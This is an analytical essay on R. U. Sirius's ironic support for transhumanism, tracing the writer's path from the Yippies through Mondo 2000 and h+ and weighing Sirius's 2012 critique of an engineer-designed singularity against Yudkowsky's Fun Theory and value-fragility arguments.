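# R. U. Sirius's ironic support for transhumanism and his criticism of its singularitarian and libertarian wings

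## Who R. U. Sirius is and which movements the criticism concerns

R. U. Sirius is the pen name of Ken Goffman (born 1952), an American writer, editor and musician who co-founded the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and later edited *h+*, the magazine of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. For four decades Sirius has argued for using technology to radically change human bodies, minds and economies, while making fun of people who treat that idea as a creed. Sirius also argues that neither big capital nor authoritarian government should control the outcome, and that engineers should not impose their own idea of a human being on everyone else.

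### From the Yippies to *Mondo 2000*

Sirius was involved in politics before technology. On a Mindplex podcast, he confirmed that he had formed a chapter of the Yippies in Binghamton, New York, which lasted from 1970 to 1973. The Yippies, or Youth International Party, were an American radical group of the late 1960s known for political pranks. Their most famous member, Abbie Hoffman, published *Steal This Book*, a guide to living for free off a rich society's leftovers, in 1971.

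Sirius took the idea of post-scarcity from this milieu. The idea is that machines can end want and tedious work if people share what the machines produce. Other parts of the counterculture wanted to go back to the land, but Sirius preferred to "let the machines do it", as he said in The Tonearm's podcast interview *R.U. Sirius* (2024). He traced the thought to the Dadaists, the Yippies and the Diggers, anarchists who gave away food in San Francisco. On this view, technology had already made scarcity unnecessary by the 1960s, and capitalists kept it going because they needed wage workers. Sirius conceded in the same interview that the idea was probably premature then and might still be.

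In an addendum on the Mondo 2000 website, Sirius also makes the more playful claim that the Yippies started the digital revolution, and he calls the historical ground for it "solid-if-hallucinatory". His argument relies on the phone phreaks, hobbyists who learned to manipulate the telephone network and make free calls. Hoffman co-founded the first magazine devoted mainly to phreaking, and the best-known phreak, John Draper, spent time at the Yippies' New York headquarters. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak then funded the beginnings of Apple by selling "blue boxes", the devices phreaks used. These links show that the two scenes overlapped, but not that one caused the other.

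Sirius came to transhumanism through Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist who became America's best-known advocate of LSD. In the mid-1970s Leary proposed a programme called SMI²LE, short for space migration, intelligence increase (the squared I) and life extension. It rested on a theory of eight "circuits" in the brain, which the novelist Robert Anton Wilson expanded. Sirius sets out the theory in *From “Freaks In The Machine”*, a glossary for a history of the magazine. In this theory, the first four circuits cover ordinary development: approach and avoidance, territory, language and dexterity, and social life. The fifth, which opens once a society has leisure, lets people treat the body as a source of pleasure as well as a tool for survival. The sixth links minds through electronic media. The seventh gives people control over their own biology, and the eighth over matter down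 to the atomic and quantum level. Drugs could open the higher circuits early and temporarily, with marijuana opening the fifth and DMT or high doses of LSD the eighth.

This has no standing as brain science, and Sirius presents it as a "meme" that inspired the magazines. But it did supply a complete argument for becoming posthuman: people are still evolving, the next stages are pleasant, and technology will bring them about. Leary and Wilson, who supplied this argument, also passed on a habit of not taking such programmes solemnly. Sirius writes that most readers took a set of attitudes from them, including "antiauthoritarian pranking over grim conformity and levity over gravity".

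An early objection to the programme also came from within the counterculture. Leary was among those who promoted colonies at the Lagrange points, where the pull of two large bodies lets a smaller one hold its position. Sirius told The Tonearm that the poet Allen Ginsberg accused Leary of wanting to leave the planet and its people behind like a broken eggshell.

After an LSD trip in 1980, Sirius decided to launch a "Neopsychedelic Wave" that would combine the optimism of the 1960s with the speed and toughness of punk. He did this through *High Frontiers*, a magazine about psychedelic drugs and the future that began in California in 1984. By 1988 it was selling 18,000 copies, a solid figure for a small independent magazine. Sirius renamed it *Reality Hackers* that year, after reading the cyberpunk fiction of William Gibson and Bruce Sterling. The glossary defines a reality hacker as someone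 who treats reality as a technological system that can be hacked.

The next change of name was more commercial. Sirius had seen a television programme called *Science 2000*, with advertisements for *Furnishing 2000*, and proposed to "use 2000 to sell stuff", according to Plutopia News Network's podcast episode *R.U. Sirius*. The co-founder Alison Bailey Kennedy, who wrote as Queen Mu, suggested "Mondo" because it would make a good logo. The first issue of *Mondo 2000* came out in 1989, in place of the seventh issue of *Reality Hackers*.

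Sirius was editor-in-chief of *Mondo 2000* until 1993, four or five years before it closed. The magazine covered virtual reality, smart drugs, hacking, music and fashion, and its publishers put its peak distribution at about 100,000. Its opening manifesto announced the end of artificial scarcity and invited readers to become "the bionic Angel", so it drew on both Leary and the Yippies from the start. In 1992 Sirius told the Los Angeles Times that the emerging culture offered a chance of "changing what it means to be a human being". Critics disputed the magazine's politics almost at once, and *Ninja Hackers and Pricey Lettuce* (Chess, 2026) revisits one of the first attacks, from 1991.

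### *h+*, *Transcendence* and the years since

Sirius co-wrote *Design for Dying* (1998) with Leary and published a history of countercultures in 2004. Sirius became directly involved with organised transhumanism around 2007, when Humanity+ asked Sirius to create a magazine. *h+* appeared in 2008, and Sirius edited it until 2010. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with the philosopher Émile Torres, Sirius (2023) recalls the start of a planning meeting for the magazine. Sirius expected the organisers to be libertarians and warned them that they were hiring "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One of them claimed the same label, and another was not sure about the libertarian streak.

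Sirius told Gizmodo during the *h+* years that the themes were much the same as in the 1990s. But the audience had changed, because enough small technical advances had accumulated for investors, scientists and engineers to take the subject seriously.

From 2011 to 2012 Sirius ran a website, Acceler8or, where the essay *Steal This Singularity* first appeared. He then wrote *Transcendence: The Disinformation Encyclopedia of Transhumanism and the Singularity* with Jay Cornell, a writer and web developer who had also worked on *h+*. Lifeboat Foundation's *New Book* (2015) gives the publication date as 1 January 2015. io9's *An Irreverent Guide To Transhumanism And The Singularity* called the book "witty, snide, and incredibly informative".

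Until late 2023, Sirius wrote columns for Mindplex, the online magazine of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine able to do any intellectual task that people can). In a May 2024 interview with The Tonearm, Sirius described the columns as "ambiguous to cynical" and said that almost all work since they ended had been music. Lyrics suit Sirius's temperament, according to the interview, because it is easier to avoid being pinned down in a song than in an essay.

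Later sources support this. In September 2024 Sirius and Shira Chess, a media scholar at the University of Georgia, announced a contract for *Freaks in the Machine*, a history of *Mondo 2000*, and in October Sirius discussed the same history for the Plutopia News Network. The following spring, Mondo 2000's *Music & Multimedia Bash Gathers the Cool Futuristic Tribes at Gray Area* (2025) announced the first concert by the band R.U. Sirius & Phriendz. It promised dancing and opposition to the state of the nation, and did not mention transhumanism.

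### The movements

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to change their bodies and minds beyond present human limits. Reason's *Nick Gillespie Interviews RU Sirius and Jay Cornell on Transhumanism* describes it as "radical, self-directed human evolution". Its supporters vary in politics and religion. Sirius found around 2007 that many members of Humanity+ regarded themselves as ordinary liberals. In the 2023 interview, Torres named a democratic socialist, James Hughes, among the movement's figures and mentioned its Mormons. Torres had once been a transhumanist too, reasoning that nobody could stop the technologies and that it was sensible to help steer them.

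Extropianism is the largely libertarian strand of transhumanism that Max More and others organised from the late 1980s. More studied at Oxford and was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension (freezing after death in the hope of later revival). He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. The Observer (1995) describes how More and Tom Morrow developed their ideas there, drawing on virtual reality, online communities and smart drugs. *Mondo 2000* covered the same subjects, and Sirius based his expectations of the *h+* organisers on his dealings with Extropians.

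Singularitarians add to transhumanism the belief that a singularity, roughly the arrival of machines smarter than people, is coming, and that bringing it about well is a central task. Their most famous advocate is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. Their public meeting place was the Singularity Summit, a conference series, and Sirius's visit in 2012 prompted the cultural half of *Steal This Singularity*. Transhumanists need not share these beliefs, and Sirius told Gizmodo that many do not believe in the singularity at all. He had put its likelihood at 10 per cent in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Interview with RU Sirius* (2004).

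Rationalism here means the community around the site LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and has little to do with the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members try to reason better, and many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI. The community overlaps heavily with singularitarianism, but their aims sometimes differ. By 2023, for example, Yudkowsky wanted to hold AI back until people were ready for it.

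Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat all of these as one bundle and coined the acronym TESCREAL for it. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to minds spreading through the universe and remaking it. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good, and longtermists hold that the most important effects of what we do now are on the very distant future.

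Torres illustrates longtermism with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which assumes a 1 per cent chance that there will be 10⁵² digital lifetimes. Expected value multiplies the size of a good by its probability, so a good that large has a high expected value at almost any probability, however small. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by as little as 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ human lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. The early definition of existential risk that Torres cites covered anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation, not only the death of everyone alive.

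Sirius called this "a bizarre iteration of transhumanism" and did not remember encountering it at *h+*. People there talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements, and treated uploading minds into computers as remote speculation. In 2012 Sirius criticized singularitarians and, in passing, LessWrong, but he did not criticize longtermism until 2023.

The bundle is nonetheless closer to Sirius's own sources than that surprise suggests. Aragorn Eloff's article *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL*, published on Sirius's website in August 2023, drew a fairly direct line from the TESCREAL thinkers back to Leary and the magazine. The bundle's aims support this link. Torres lists them as radical abundance, re-engineering ourselves, immortality and the colonisation of space. Leary's SMI²LE included the last three, and the Yippies shared the first. Leary's programme lacked both the plan to achieve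 these aims by building a superintelligent machine and the arithmetic that weighs trillions of future people against the living.

### What "singularity" means

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for a limit on knowledge. Once minds far beyond ours exist, he argued, we can no more predict what happens next than a worm could predict human affairs. Kurzweil uses the word for an acceleration in technical progress, which he projects along a curve to a date, 2045. His version therefore invites detailed descriptions of life after the singularity, which Vinge's gives no grounds for.

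The two versions would also fail for different reasons. Kurzweil's depends on the curve continuing, and in 2023 Torres objected that climate catastrophe could break it. Sirius offered Kurzweil's reply, that the curve had continued through two world wars, Mao and Pol Pot, but then agreed with Torres that climate change was different. Vinge's version doesn't require a steady curve, but someone has to build the superior minds. Torres treats the intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own design and each improvement speeds up the next, as a separate idea and is very sceptical of it.

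Sirius uses the word "singularity" in two ways. The strict sense is Vinge's: "the point where the AIs get smarter than us", after which prediction stops. The loose sense appears at the start of *Steal This Singularity*, which the Kurzweil Library reprinted in October 2012. There the word is only a label for "a future radically transformed by technology". In the addendum on the Mondo 2000 site, Sirius says the title has almost nothing to do with machines smarter than people: "I just like the name." He has also stretched the term to describe a "social singularity", which shares Vinge's idea of incomprehension but doesn't involve smarter machines. It refers to the moment when a billion people found themselves together online and nobody understood what was happening to them.

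The 2012 essay uses "singularity" in both the loose and strict senses without saying when it switches. Its political claim, that big capital and authoritarian government should not dominate the transhuman future, depends only on the loose sense and would stand even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Sirius later asks what would become of human strangeness if engineers created a vastly superior mind, and says the worry may matter little if development stops short of the singularity. He is using the strict sense there, so how pressing the worry is depends on how likely Vinge's singularity is.

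## Supporting transhumanism without believing in it

In 2004 Sirius told a transhumanist magazine that he embraced no belief systems and was only a "fuzzy believer". He then gave his beliefs as percentages, which Boing Boing reprinted:

| What Sirius expected in 2004 | Degree of belief |
|---|---|
| People will live beyond the present biological limit | 95% |
| This will work out well socially and politically | 50% |
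| People will get precise control over their minds and moods | 95% |
| Most of humanity will fare very badly | 60% |
| Something very much like the singularity will occur | 10% |
| It will occur in Sirius's lifetime | 1% |

The numbers are offhand, but they separate whether the technology will work from whether it will benefit people. Sirius was almost sure that it would work and gave no better than even odds that it would turn out well. He put the chance that longer lives work out well at 50 per cent and the chance that most of humanity fares badly at 60 per cent. These add up to 110 per cent, which implies at least a 10 per cent chance of both at once, with most people having no share in the success. Sirius may not have intended this inference, but he worried about much the same outcome ten years later.

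A person can reasonably support a project on such odds, because people can try for an outcome without predicting it. If longer lives and adjustable moods are coming anyway, a supporter can act on the even chance that they turn out well. The singularity, at 10 per cent, adds little to the case. But if the technology itself will ruin most people's lives, the sensible course is to oppose it. Sirius thinks inertia is the greater danger. In an interview with Nick Gillespie, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity…*, he argued that without cleaner energy and other new tools people would go on fighting over territory and resources. His support depends heavily on this belief, though he never put a percentage on it.

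Sirius does have hopes for transhumanism. In the glossary to his *Mondo 2000* history, he describes imagining a humanity free of poverty, unhappy labour, racism, national boundaries and the biological limits on experience. He called this "The Total Fucking Transmutation of Everything", a name that makes the hope hard to repeat seriously.

### The 2014 comments

Sirius explained his position most fully in answers to Peter Rothman for the *h+* website. *Some Comments About The Transhumanist Project* (Sirius, 2014) begins by defining transhumanism as the right of individuals, and possibly of large groups or the whole species, to enhance themselves and experiment with directing their own evolution. Sirius means that people might literally become something other than human in their biology or perception, a change that glasses and mobile phones do not bring about.

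That is narrower than a definition he had discussed six years earlier. In io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall* (2008), Sirius said his friend Ramez Naam argued that anyone who wears glasses or takes birth control pills is a transhumanist, and refused the label as banal. Sirius replied that most people choose their enhancements à la carte, while members of the movement also defend everybody else's right to choose almost any enhancement. Someone can defend that right without believing that the results will be good.

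Sirius then separates transhumanism from optimism and from rationalism. He calls rationality and technology "stuff that actually works" and says nobody will become posthuman without them, but he sees them as tools rather than a worldview. In his view, someone can use reason to live well without thinking it is the main thing in living, friendship or understanding what life is about. He says that one can only respond with satire to people who think themselves "pretty darn rational".

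Sirius says his continued support is "partly a rare acquiescence to foolish consistency", a play on Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that a foolish consistency is the hobgoblin of little minds. He has backed the idea since Leary and would like to see whether it can still win. He hopes that, with engineers and scientists in the lead, "alternatively minded mutant types" might pull off a few tricks and make a mean, heavily surveilled civilisation more generous. He also thought that the tools were accumulating while the culture and the environment were heading for "epic failure". These are weak reasons, because they rest on loyalty to an old hope and would not persuade anyone who does not already share it.

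Sirius raises stronger objections in the same piece. One is that transhumanists tend to assume that enhancements have no drawbacks. He cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that our extensions come with amputations, meaning that a technology that extends one ability lets another wither. Sirius's example is that the attention people now give to virtual life may harm their social lives and relationships. He adds that anyone who takes progress for granted should look at the gloomier results of the Enlightenment, including, in his view, environmental wreckage and rising suicides.

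His last objection concerns what he calls soft coercion. No one chooses the society they are born into. If it is a competitive economy in which some people enhance themselves and artificial creatures also compete, a newcomer may have no place in it and no way out, even if nobody forces an enhancement on anyone. Sirius concludes that transhumanists must do more than demand to be left alone. They should provide "spaces for evasion" for people who do not want to live with all the consequences of the experiment.

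One reader commented that transhumanists could respect other people's right to live in their own way, and that enhanced humans might go to the stars and leave the Earth to the rest. This would work if the two groups lived apart, but goodwill does not protect the unenhanced as long as both groups share one labour market. Sirius does not say what a space for evasion would look like or who would pay for it. He ends by accepting the gifts of the Age of Reason anyway, including vaccines, refrigeration, cochlear implants and civil liberties.

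### More years, or a different life

Transhumanists who argue in earnest usually start from human limits. People live for seven or eight decades, forget things and have little control over their moods. Just as a chimpanzee cannot grasp what it is like to be human, unenhanced people may be unable to imagine some valuable ways of living. About 150,000 people die every day without the chance to find out, so these transhumanists consider delay terrible and want everyone to have access to enhancement as soon as possible. Careful advocates also worry about inequality and put avoiding human extinction first. They differ from Sirius more in their urgency, which comes from confidence that an enhanced life is worth pursuing, than in how many dangers they see.

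Sirius is not sure that he wants a transhumanist future for himself. In *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, Sirius and Cornell (2015) answered questions on the Well, an early online community, about their encyclopedia. Sirius pointed out that transhumanists are "they" in the book and never "I". He said he would like a very long and healthy life in a civilisation that did not disgust or exhaust him, but doubted that he would see such a civilisation. He did not want cryonics: "I'm not currently craving a return engagement." But he would take any treatment that relieved the problems of ageing, just as he took his medicine, even if it kept him alive past 120. In practice, he might make the same choices as a believer.

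A comic piece on the Mondo 2000 website, *What If A New Technology Forces Everyone to be Honest?*, expresses the doubt about enhancement through a story. It has no byline in the site's archive, but the writer mentions raising a similar question in an earlier piece for *H+*, so Sirius very probably wrote it. It starts from a 2011 news report about Estonian researchers who had applied magnetic stimulation to the brains of 16 volunteers. The report suggested that such interference could make lying impossible. Sirius imagines the technique built into a ring that anyone can point at anyone else.

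At a rally, a protester aims the ring at a politician who is denouncing homosexuality, and the politician announces that he desires a man in the crowd. At home, Jill points it at Jack and asks about her hair. He says it looks terrible, the exchange gets worse, and they divorce after months of bickering. Jack soon dies of a heart attack. A white lie would have given them both a small, pleasant dose of the hormone oxytocin and lowered their stress. Politicians buy surgical implants that block the ring, and everyone believes their lies because the ring is assumed to keep them honest.

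At the end, Sirius asks whether enhancement is "simply a matter of more", meaning more years, muscle or brain power, or a matter of depth and complexity. Perhaps people improve only when a technology is difficult, even painful, to use and changes how they think and behave. He says the answer isn't obvious, and his own story supports this. The ring gives people more of one ability but makes most of them worse off, which counts against the first view. But the ring is also painful and changes how people behave, and it still doesn't help Jack and Jill.

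Sirius leaned further towards one side in *Transcendence*, where a passage recommends Leary as a guide to keeping self-enhancement aimed at "a humane, playful, novelty-rich culture" rather than at piling up IQ points and years for their own sake. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco (2015) quotes the passage in *Cosmism in "Transcendence"*.

### Irony as a reflex

By 2024 Sirius made only modest claims for his irony. An interviewer for The Tonearm recalled his old remark that any ism makes him sarcastic, and asked whether he was an ironic person or used irony as a tool. Sirius said he was probably more ironic than before, "because things seem pretty hopeless, so why not?" He called it a reflex and a way of keeping his distance, and named Andy Warhol as the master of it. He did not think it politically noble and saw only "a little tinge of righteousness" in it, because he thought it important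 to tweak people who take themselves too seriously. Asked whether he was a nihilist, he said he avoided isms, including nihilism.

Sirius objects to certainty more than to any particular doctrine. When io9 asked him about the jibe that the singularity is the "Rapture of the Nerds", he found it funny but described himself as agnostic. He suggested that people who are sure it will happen and people who are sure it won't probably have similar characters and different temperaments. He also thought that believers in any ism tend to drive others away from it. Talking to Torres in 2023, he summed up his attitude to solemn people as "are you for real?", especially when they had deluded themselves into thinking they were rational.

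Some of these jokes contain an argument. Sirius told Gillespie that he found it ironic when people expect a singularity vastly beyond human understanding and are then completely sure what its politics will be. These beliefs contradict each other, so a singularitarian has to give up one of them. The remark about character is weaker, since a person's temperament doesn't affect whether their prediction is right.

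Sirius also saw the hacker collective Anonymous as an example of irony combined with action. In the 1990s he had said that a radical group of the digital age would need irony as thick as the talk-show host David Letterman's. He told The Tonearm that Anonymous later managed this by releasing playful videos alongside "genuinely radical hacks" against Scientology and in support of WikiLeaks.

### How readers took *Transcendence*

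*Transcendence* was an obvious place for Sirius to turn his irony on transhumanism itself, and he told io9 that he tried to be "both court jester and diplomat" in it. Yet Anna Call, reviewing the book for Foreword Reviews, found techno-optimism "in abundance". She enjoyed it, but complained that it argued for few of its points, that expert agreement drowned out the rare dissent and that the style gave it an almost "advertisement-like finish". Gillespie called both authors techno-optimists to their faces, and neither objects in the published transcript.

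Transhumanists were comfortable with it too. Prisco called Sirius one of the few thinkers with whom he nearly always agreed, and recommended the book as a present for a partner who ignores one's "geeky pursuits", but he warned that some of his friends in the movement would have to "reload their sense of humor" before reading about themselves. He agreed most warmly with a passage on cosmism as a laid-back transhumanism that does not insist on any one theory or technology, so he shared Sirius's dislike of dogma as well as his enthusiasm. His approval suggests that a committed transhumanist could enjoy the book without changing his mind about much, but because he already shared that dislike, it doesn't prove that the irony was harmless.

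This is partly because most of the book's chapters include extracts from articles that experts and other writers had published in *H+* and Acceler8or, so enthusiasts often describe their own subjects. Cornell also influenced the tone. He told io9 that he hoped the book would help people see the optimistic side of the future again. In the same interview, Sirius said he expected bad weather, conflict and "bad memes" to take over in that decade or the next "and never let go".

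Critics had made a similar complaint about *Mondo 2000*. *The web as exception*, Stevenson's (2013) doctoral thesis on new media, discusses the media scholar Vivian Sobchack, who saw the magazine's celebration of virtual worlds as escapism. It also discusses the view that the magazine's cool style glossed over its flawed politics. Stevenson himself treats the style as part of the magazine's vision of the future. He also describes how the editors used phrases from hostile reviews as advertising. One cover carried the line "Guaranteed Read Proof!", taken from the *Village Voice*. Because the magazine could use bad reviews to sell copies, it was very hard to criticise and had little reason to change.

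Sirius could promote transhumanism without irony when the job called for it. His first editorial for H+ Magazine (2008) praised "the glory of transhumanism", which he saw in its habit of considering many technologies together, and urged readers to spread the word. An addendum promised dissenting views and irreverent humour, because anything less would be "stiff, boring, and dishonest". When io9 asked why he stressed how cool the future would be, he answered that Humanity+ had hired him to emphasise transhumanism. If someone had hired him to edit a magazine about coming crises, he said, people would be asking why he was so pessimistic.

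On this evidence, Sirius's irony is mostly decorative. It becomes criticism when a joke exposes a contradiction, as with the politics of an unknowable event. But he raises the objections that are harder for transhumanists to answer, about amputations and soft coercion, almost without joking in the 2014 comments.

### Expectations about AGI

Sirius's doubts about the singularity changed little in the decade after 2004. In 2008 he was "a bit on the skeptical side", though he found Kurzweil's curve self-consistent. In 2015 he told io9 that he doubted AGI would exceed human intelligence this century in any way that people could discuss meaningfully, because it would be so different from ours. On the Well he predicted that advanced AI would be more useful than people but incapable of fun or of valuing experience, and so would end up as a tool rather than humanity's successor. He added that he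 could be wrong, and he told his and Cornell's readers that virtually everyone working on AGI expected machines to surpass people, in anything from ten years to several hundred. He did not fear such machines much, and in Slashdot's *R.U. Sirius Co-Authors New Book On Transhumanism* he was more worried about control by government or big capital.

The firmest doubts in the 2023 conversation came from Torres, who saw no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI and would have bet against a singularity by 2045. Sirius cited other people's estimate of 10 to 20 years and said they might manage it if civilisation held together that long. He also repeated the physicist Michio Kaku's description of ChatGPT as a glorified tape recorder.

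AI has since advanced much faster than the sceptical remarks allowed for, and by late 2026 Kaku's comparison of it to a tape recorder no longer fit. The estimate of 10 to 20 years that Sirius relayed in 2023 points to some time between 2033, when he would turn 81, and 2043, when he would turn 91. If that estimate is even roughly right, 1 per cent was too low for his chance of seeing machines smarter than people. Their early arrival would not settle whether longer lives work out well or whether most of humanity fares badly, and his support for transhumanism always had more to do with those questions than with the date of the singularity.

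## The objection to a singularity designed by engineers

Whether a singularity turned out well would depend partly on who designed it. Sirius formed his clearest view of the designers on a day in October 2012, when he spent an afternoon at the Singularity Summit. A journalist from The Verge asked what he thought of it, and he said it had been "pretty interesting". He later thought it was perhaps telling that he hadn't used a superlative. On the way home he and a companion took a wrong turn and crawled through Chinatown, where old women were inspecting vegetables and men stood talking on a corner. Nobody seemed to be smiling, but he sensed that people were enjoying themselves.

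That evening he watched *I'm Still Here*, Casey Affleck's hoax documentary about the actor Joaquin Phoenix giving up films to become a rapper. In the full text of *Steal This Singularity*, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Sirius dwells on a scene in which Phoenix plays terrible home recordings to the producer Sean Combs. Combs has a cool image to protect on camera, and he cannot tell whether this is a prank, a desperate man who needs help, or a well-paid job on a hopeless record. Sirius was just as unsure whether he was watching performance art or a breakdown, and the only purpose he could find in it was "to see what happens".

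As Sirius prepared for sleep, he realised that he could remember nothing he had heard at the Summit, though he did not even think the film was that good. The experience gave him an example of something he valued and thought "a proper singularitarian" would ignore. It proves little about the talks, since he had just watched the film.

### The argument and its condition

Sirius wrote a rant rather than a proof, but his argument has four steps:

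1. Engineers and programmers have a narrow idea of what human beings are.
2. If they build a vastly superior intelligence, it will impose that idea on everyone.
3. The idea leaves out much that is worth keeping, such as art, sex, ecstasy and behaviour that makes no sense.
4. Outsiders must therefore hijack the engineers' singularity and "recode it or uncode it".

The outsiders are tricksters, freaks, surrealists and hedonists. Sirius wants them to keep open "liminal spaces", in-between places that no single scheme controls.

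The danger depends on what the engineers build. If people only get tools that amplify their abilities, Sirius sees "a reasonable hope for a diversity of mindstyles". Some people would keep refining their rationality in LessWrong communities, others would live in a permanent version of Burning Man, the desert festival of art and self-expression, and most would spend time in both. He worries about artificial intelligences that replace people, or that merge with them and dominate their original brains.

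Sirius then turns from claims to questions, asking whether anyone would still dance to James Brown in ecstasy and what would happen to the traits that produced Arthur Rimbaud, Salvador Dalí and Bob Dylan. He doesn't explain why a superior intelligence would get rid of them. He also makes a future without superintelligence sound safer than it is, since the soft coercion he described in 2014 could still push people towards the most productive mindstyle.

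### How narrow is the engineers' idea?

Sirius noticed no role for artists at the Summit. To him, sex seemed "almost unmentionable" and heightened states of consciousness were missing. The programme mostly supports him. *Singularity Summit*, the conference archive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists 17 recordings from 2012. Most of the speakers were scientists, technologists or writers on science, and no title mentions art or sex. The speaker closest to being an artist was Vinge, who gave the talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012). The moderator introduced him as an award-winning science fiction author.

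The animal scientist Temple Grandin spoke on how different people think differently, which sounds close to a diversity of mindstyles. According to *Human Immortality*, Mic's report on the event, she talked about getting children interested in science. Mic also found that the most common attendees were white men aged 20 to 40 with some technical background. The report shows who came and what the organisers put on stage, but a conference on technology can leave out sex without its speakers thinking it unimportant.

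Sirius also cites an interview with Kurzweil that he and a colleague, Surfdaddy Orca, conducted for *h+* a few years earlier. He recalls suggesting that a utopia might involve people feeling good and being happy. Kurzweil, he writes, "immediately leapt" to a vision of people lying around on a morphine-like high. Sirius does not quote Kurzweil's words, so the story rests on his memory. The story remains in the essay's reprint on Kurzweil's own website, the Kurzweil Library, which suggests that nobody there minded it much but does not confirm that it is accurate.

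Even if Sirius remembered correctly, Kurzweil may have mentioned the drugged utopia to reject it. The anecdote supports only the milder complaint that Kurzweil had no better picture of happiness ready. Sirius adds that he would find billions of people acting out a Western ideal of ambition scarier than billions in an opiated haze, though he doesn't think those are the only options. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that clever people keep offering either-or choices, such as believer or atheist and science or superstition. His own contrast between engineers and freaks is open to the same complaint.

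He also suspected that someone had already answered him. Singularitarians and transhumanists had produced so much theory, he conceded, that "some smarty pants" had probably swatted his objection away or absorbed it into a logical system. Yudkowsky had done something like this more than three years earlier, in a series of essays called Fun Theory, about what would make a future worth living in. His summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), advises authors and futurists to imagine an ordinary day in utopia after the novelty has worn off, because streets of gold might not be much fun after two months. Several of the laws deal with exactly what Sirius missed at the Summit:

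| Sirius's worry in 2012 | Yudkowsky's advice in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Sex hardly comes up | Make sex and romance neither effortless nor hopelessly frustrating, and do not give people artificially perfect partners |
| Ecstasy and other heightened states are missing | Engage people's senses and bodies fully, and make pleasure more abundant |
| A superior mind will overwhelm human peculiarity | Keep vastly superior minds off the human playing field, and let people make their own destinies |
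| Life will become predictable | Imagine a world loud enough to wake the neighbours and strange enough to shock its own author |
| Nobody will value a pointless prank | No law covers this, and Yudkowsky admits that he left out humour |

Yudkowsky also shares Sirius's dislike of ready-made alternatives. He tells authors to look for a world that "zogs" instead of zigging or zagging, because utopias and dystopias both tend to confirm what their authors already believed.

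Sirius and Yudkowsky still differ about pointless fun. Yudkowsky mostly values hard challenges, growing strength and a life story with lasting consequences. He also wants novelty, preferably the kind that teaches people something. Phoenix's prank teaches nobody anything, which is why Sirius likes it. Sirius might also object to writing laws about fun at all. But Yudkowsky says that his list does not rule out what it omits, and that a world without laughter would be sad.

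The claim that engineers have a narrow idea of humanity is therefore not true of singularitarian thought in general. Forethought, a research organisation, also argued in a 2025 essay series that improving the quality of the future deserves roughly as much priority as surviving to see it. Sirius can still reply that the people who build the machines need not follow a theory of fun on a website. Yudkowsky wrote his laws as advice for authors, and nothing in them shows that any AI developer has adopted them.

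### Would a superintelligence impose it?

A superintelligence would impose its makers' idea of humanity only if they managed to put that idea into it, which Yudkowsky thinks is the hard part. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he pictured all possible minds as an enormous space in which every human who ever lived takes up one tiny dot. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask what superintelligences want in general. The answer depends on which one people build, and that may not be the one they intended.

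In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one can make the whole future worthless. A machine with nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. One that shared our other values but did not care whether its feelings reflected real events might enjoy a sense of discovery forever without discovering anything.

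This partly supports Sirius's objection. If one omission can do so much damage, it matters a great deal who writes the list, and Yudkowsky's own list left out humour. But it also undermines the idea of uncoding the singularity. Sirius hopes that strangeness will flourish where the engineers' plan does not reach, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence without human values to produce something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. He writes that a strange and wonderful future "will not materialize from nowhere", because somebody has to want it and that wish has to shape what the machine does.

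Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if one system gains control of everything and nobody can correct it. If change is slower, or many systems and communities share power, people can notice that something is missing and put it back. Uncoding makes more sense in this second case, because nobody needs to get the whole list right at the start. But Sirius was already fairly hopeful about a similar world of tools and diverse mindstyles, and he recommends uncoding for the first case, where it is least likely to work.

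Recoding is more defensible, and it could take the form Yudkowsky proposes in Fun Theory, with a few stable rules, the same for everyone, so that nobody steers individual lives. That would leave room for Sirius's liminal spaces, but someone would have to write the rules and make sure the machine followed them. Sirius does not say how a surrealist or a hedonist would take part in that work.

He also asks whether a superior intelligence could experience anything as evocative as the film. Yudkowsky thinks it would not need to, because a powerful AI could probably be neither sentient nor meddlesome, and people could then have the experiences themselves. When Horgan asked whether superintelligences would feel sexual desire, Yudkowsky said that someone with enough understanding could perhaps build one that did, just as someone could build an aeroplane able to mate with birds, but that the Wright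 brothers would have had no reason to try.

### Cults, religion and "stoned nerd brainstorms"

The only religious jibe in the 2012 essay is Sirius's remark that scientists must keep up a "bordering-on-Calvinist front" to seem legitimate, which concerns scientific respectability, not faith in the singularity. Other critics link the singularity to religion much more directly. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in an extract on the bookseller Powell's website, compares singularity books in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* attributes belief in transcendent computers and mind uploading to the apocalyptic tradition of Judaism and Christianity.

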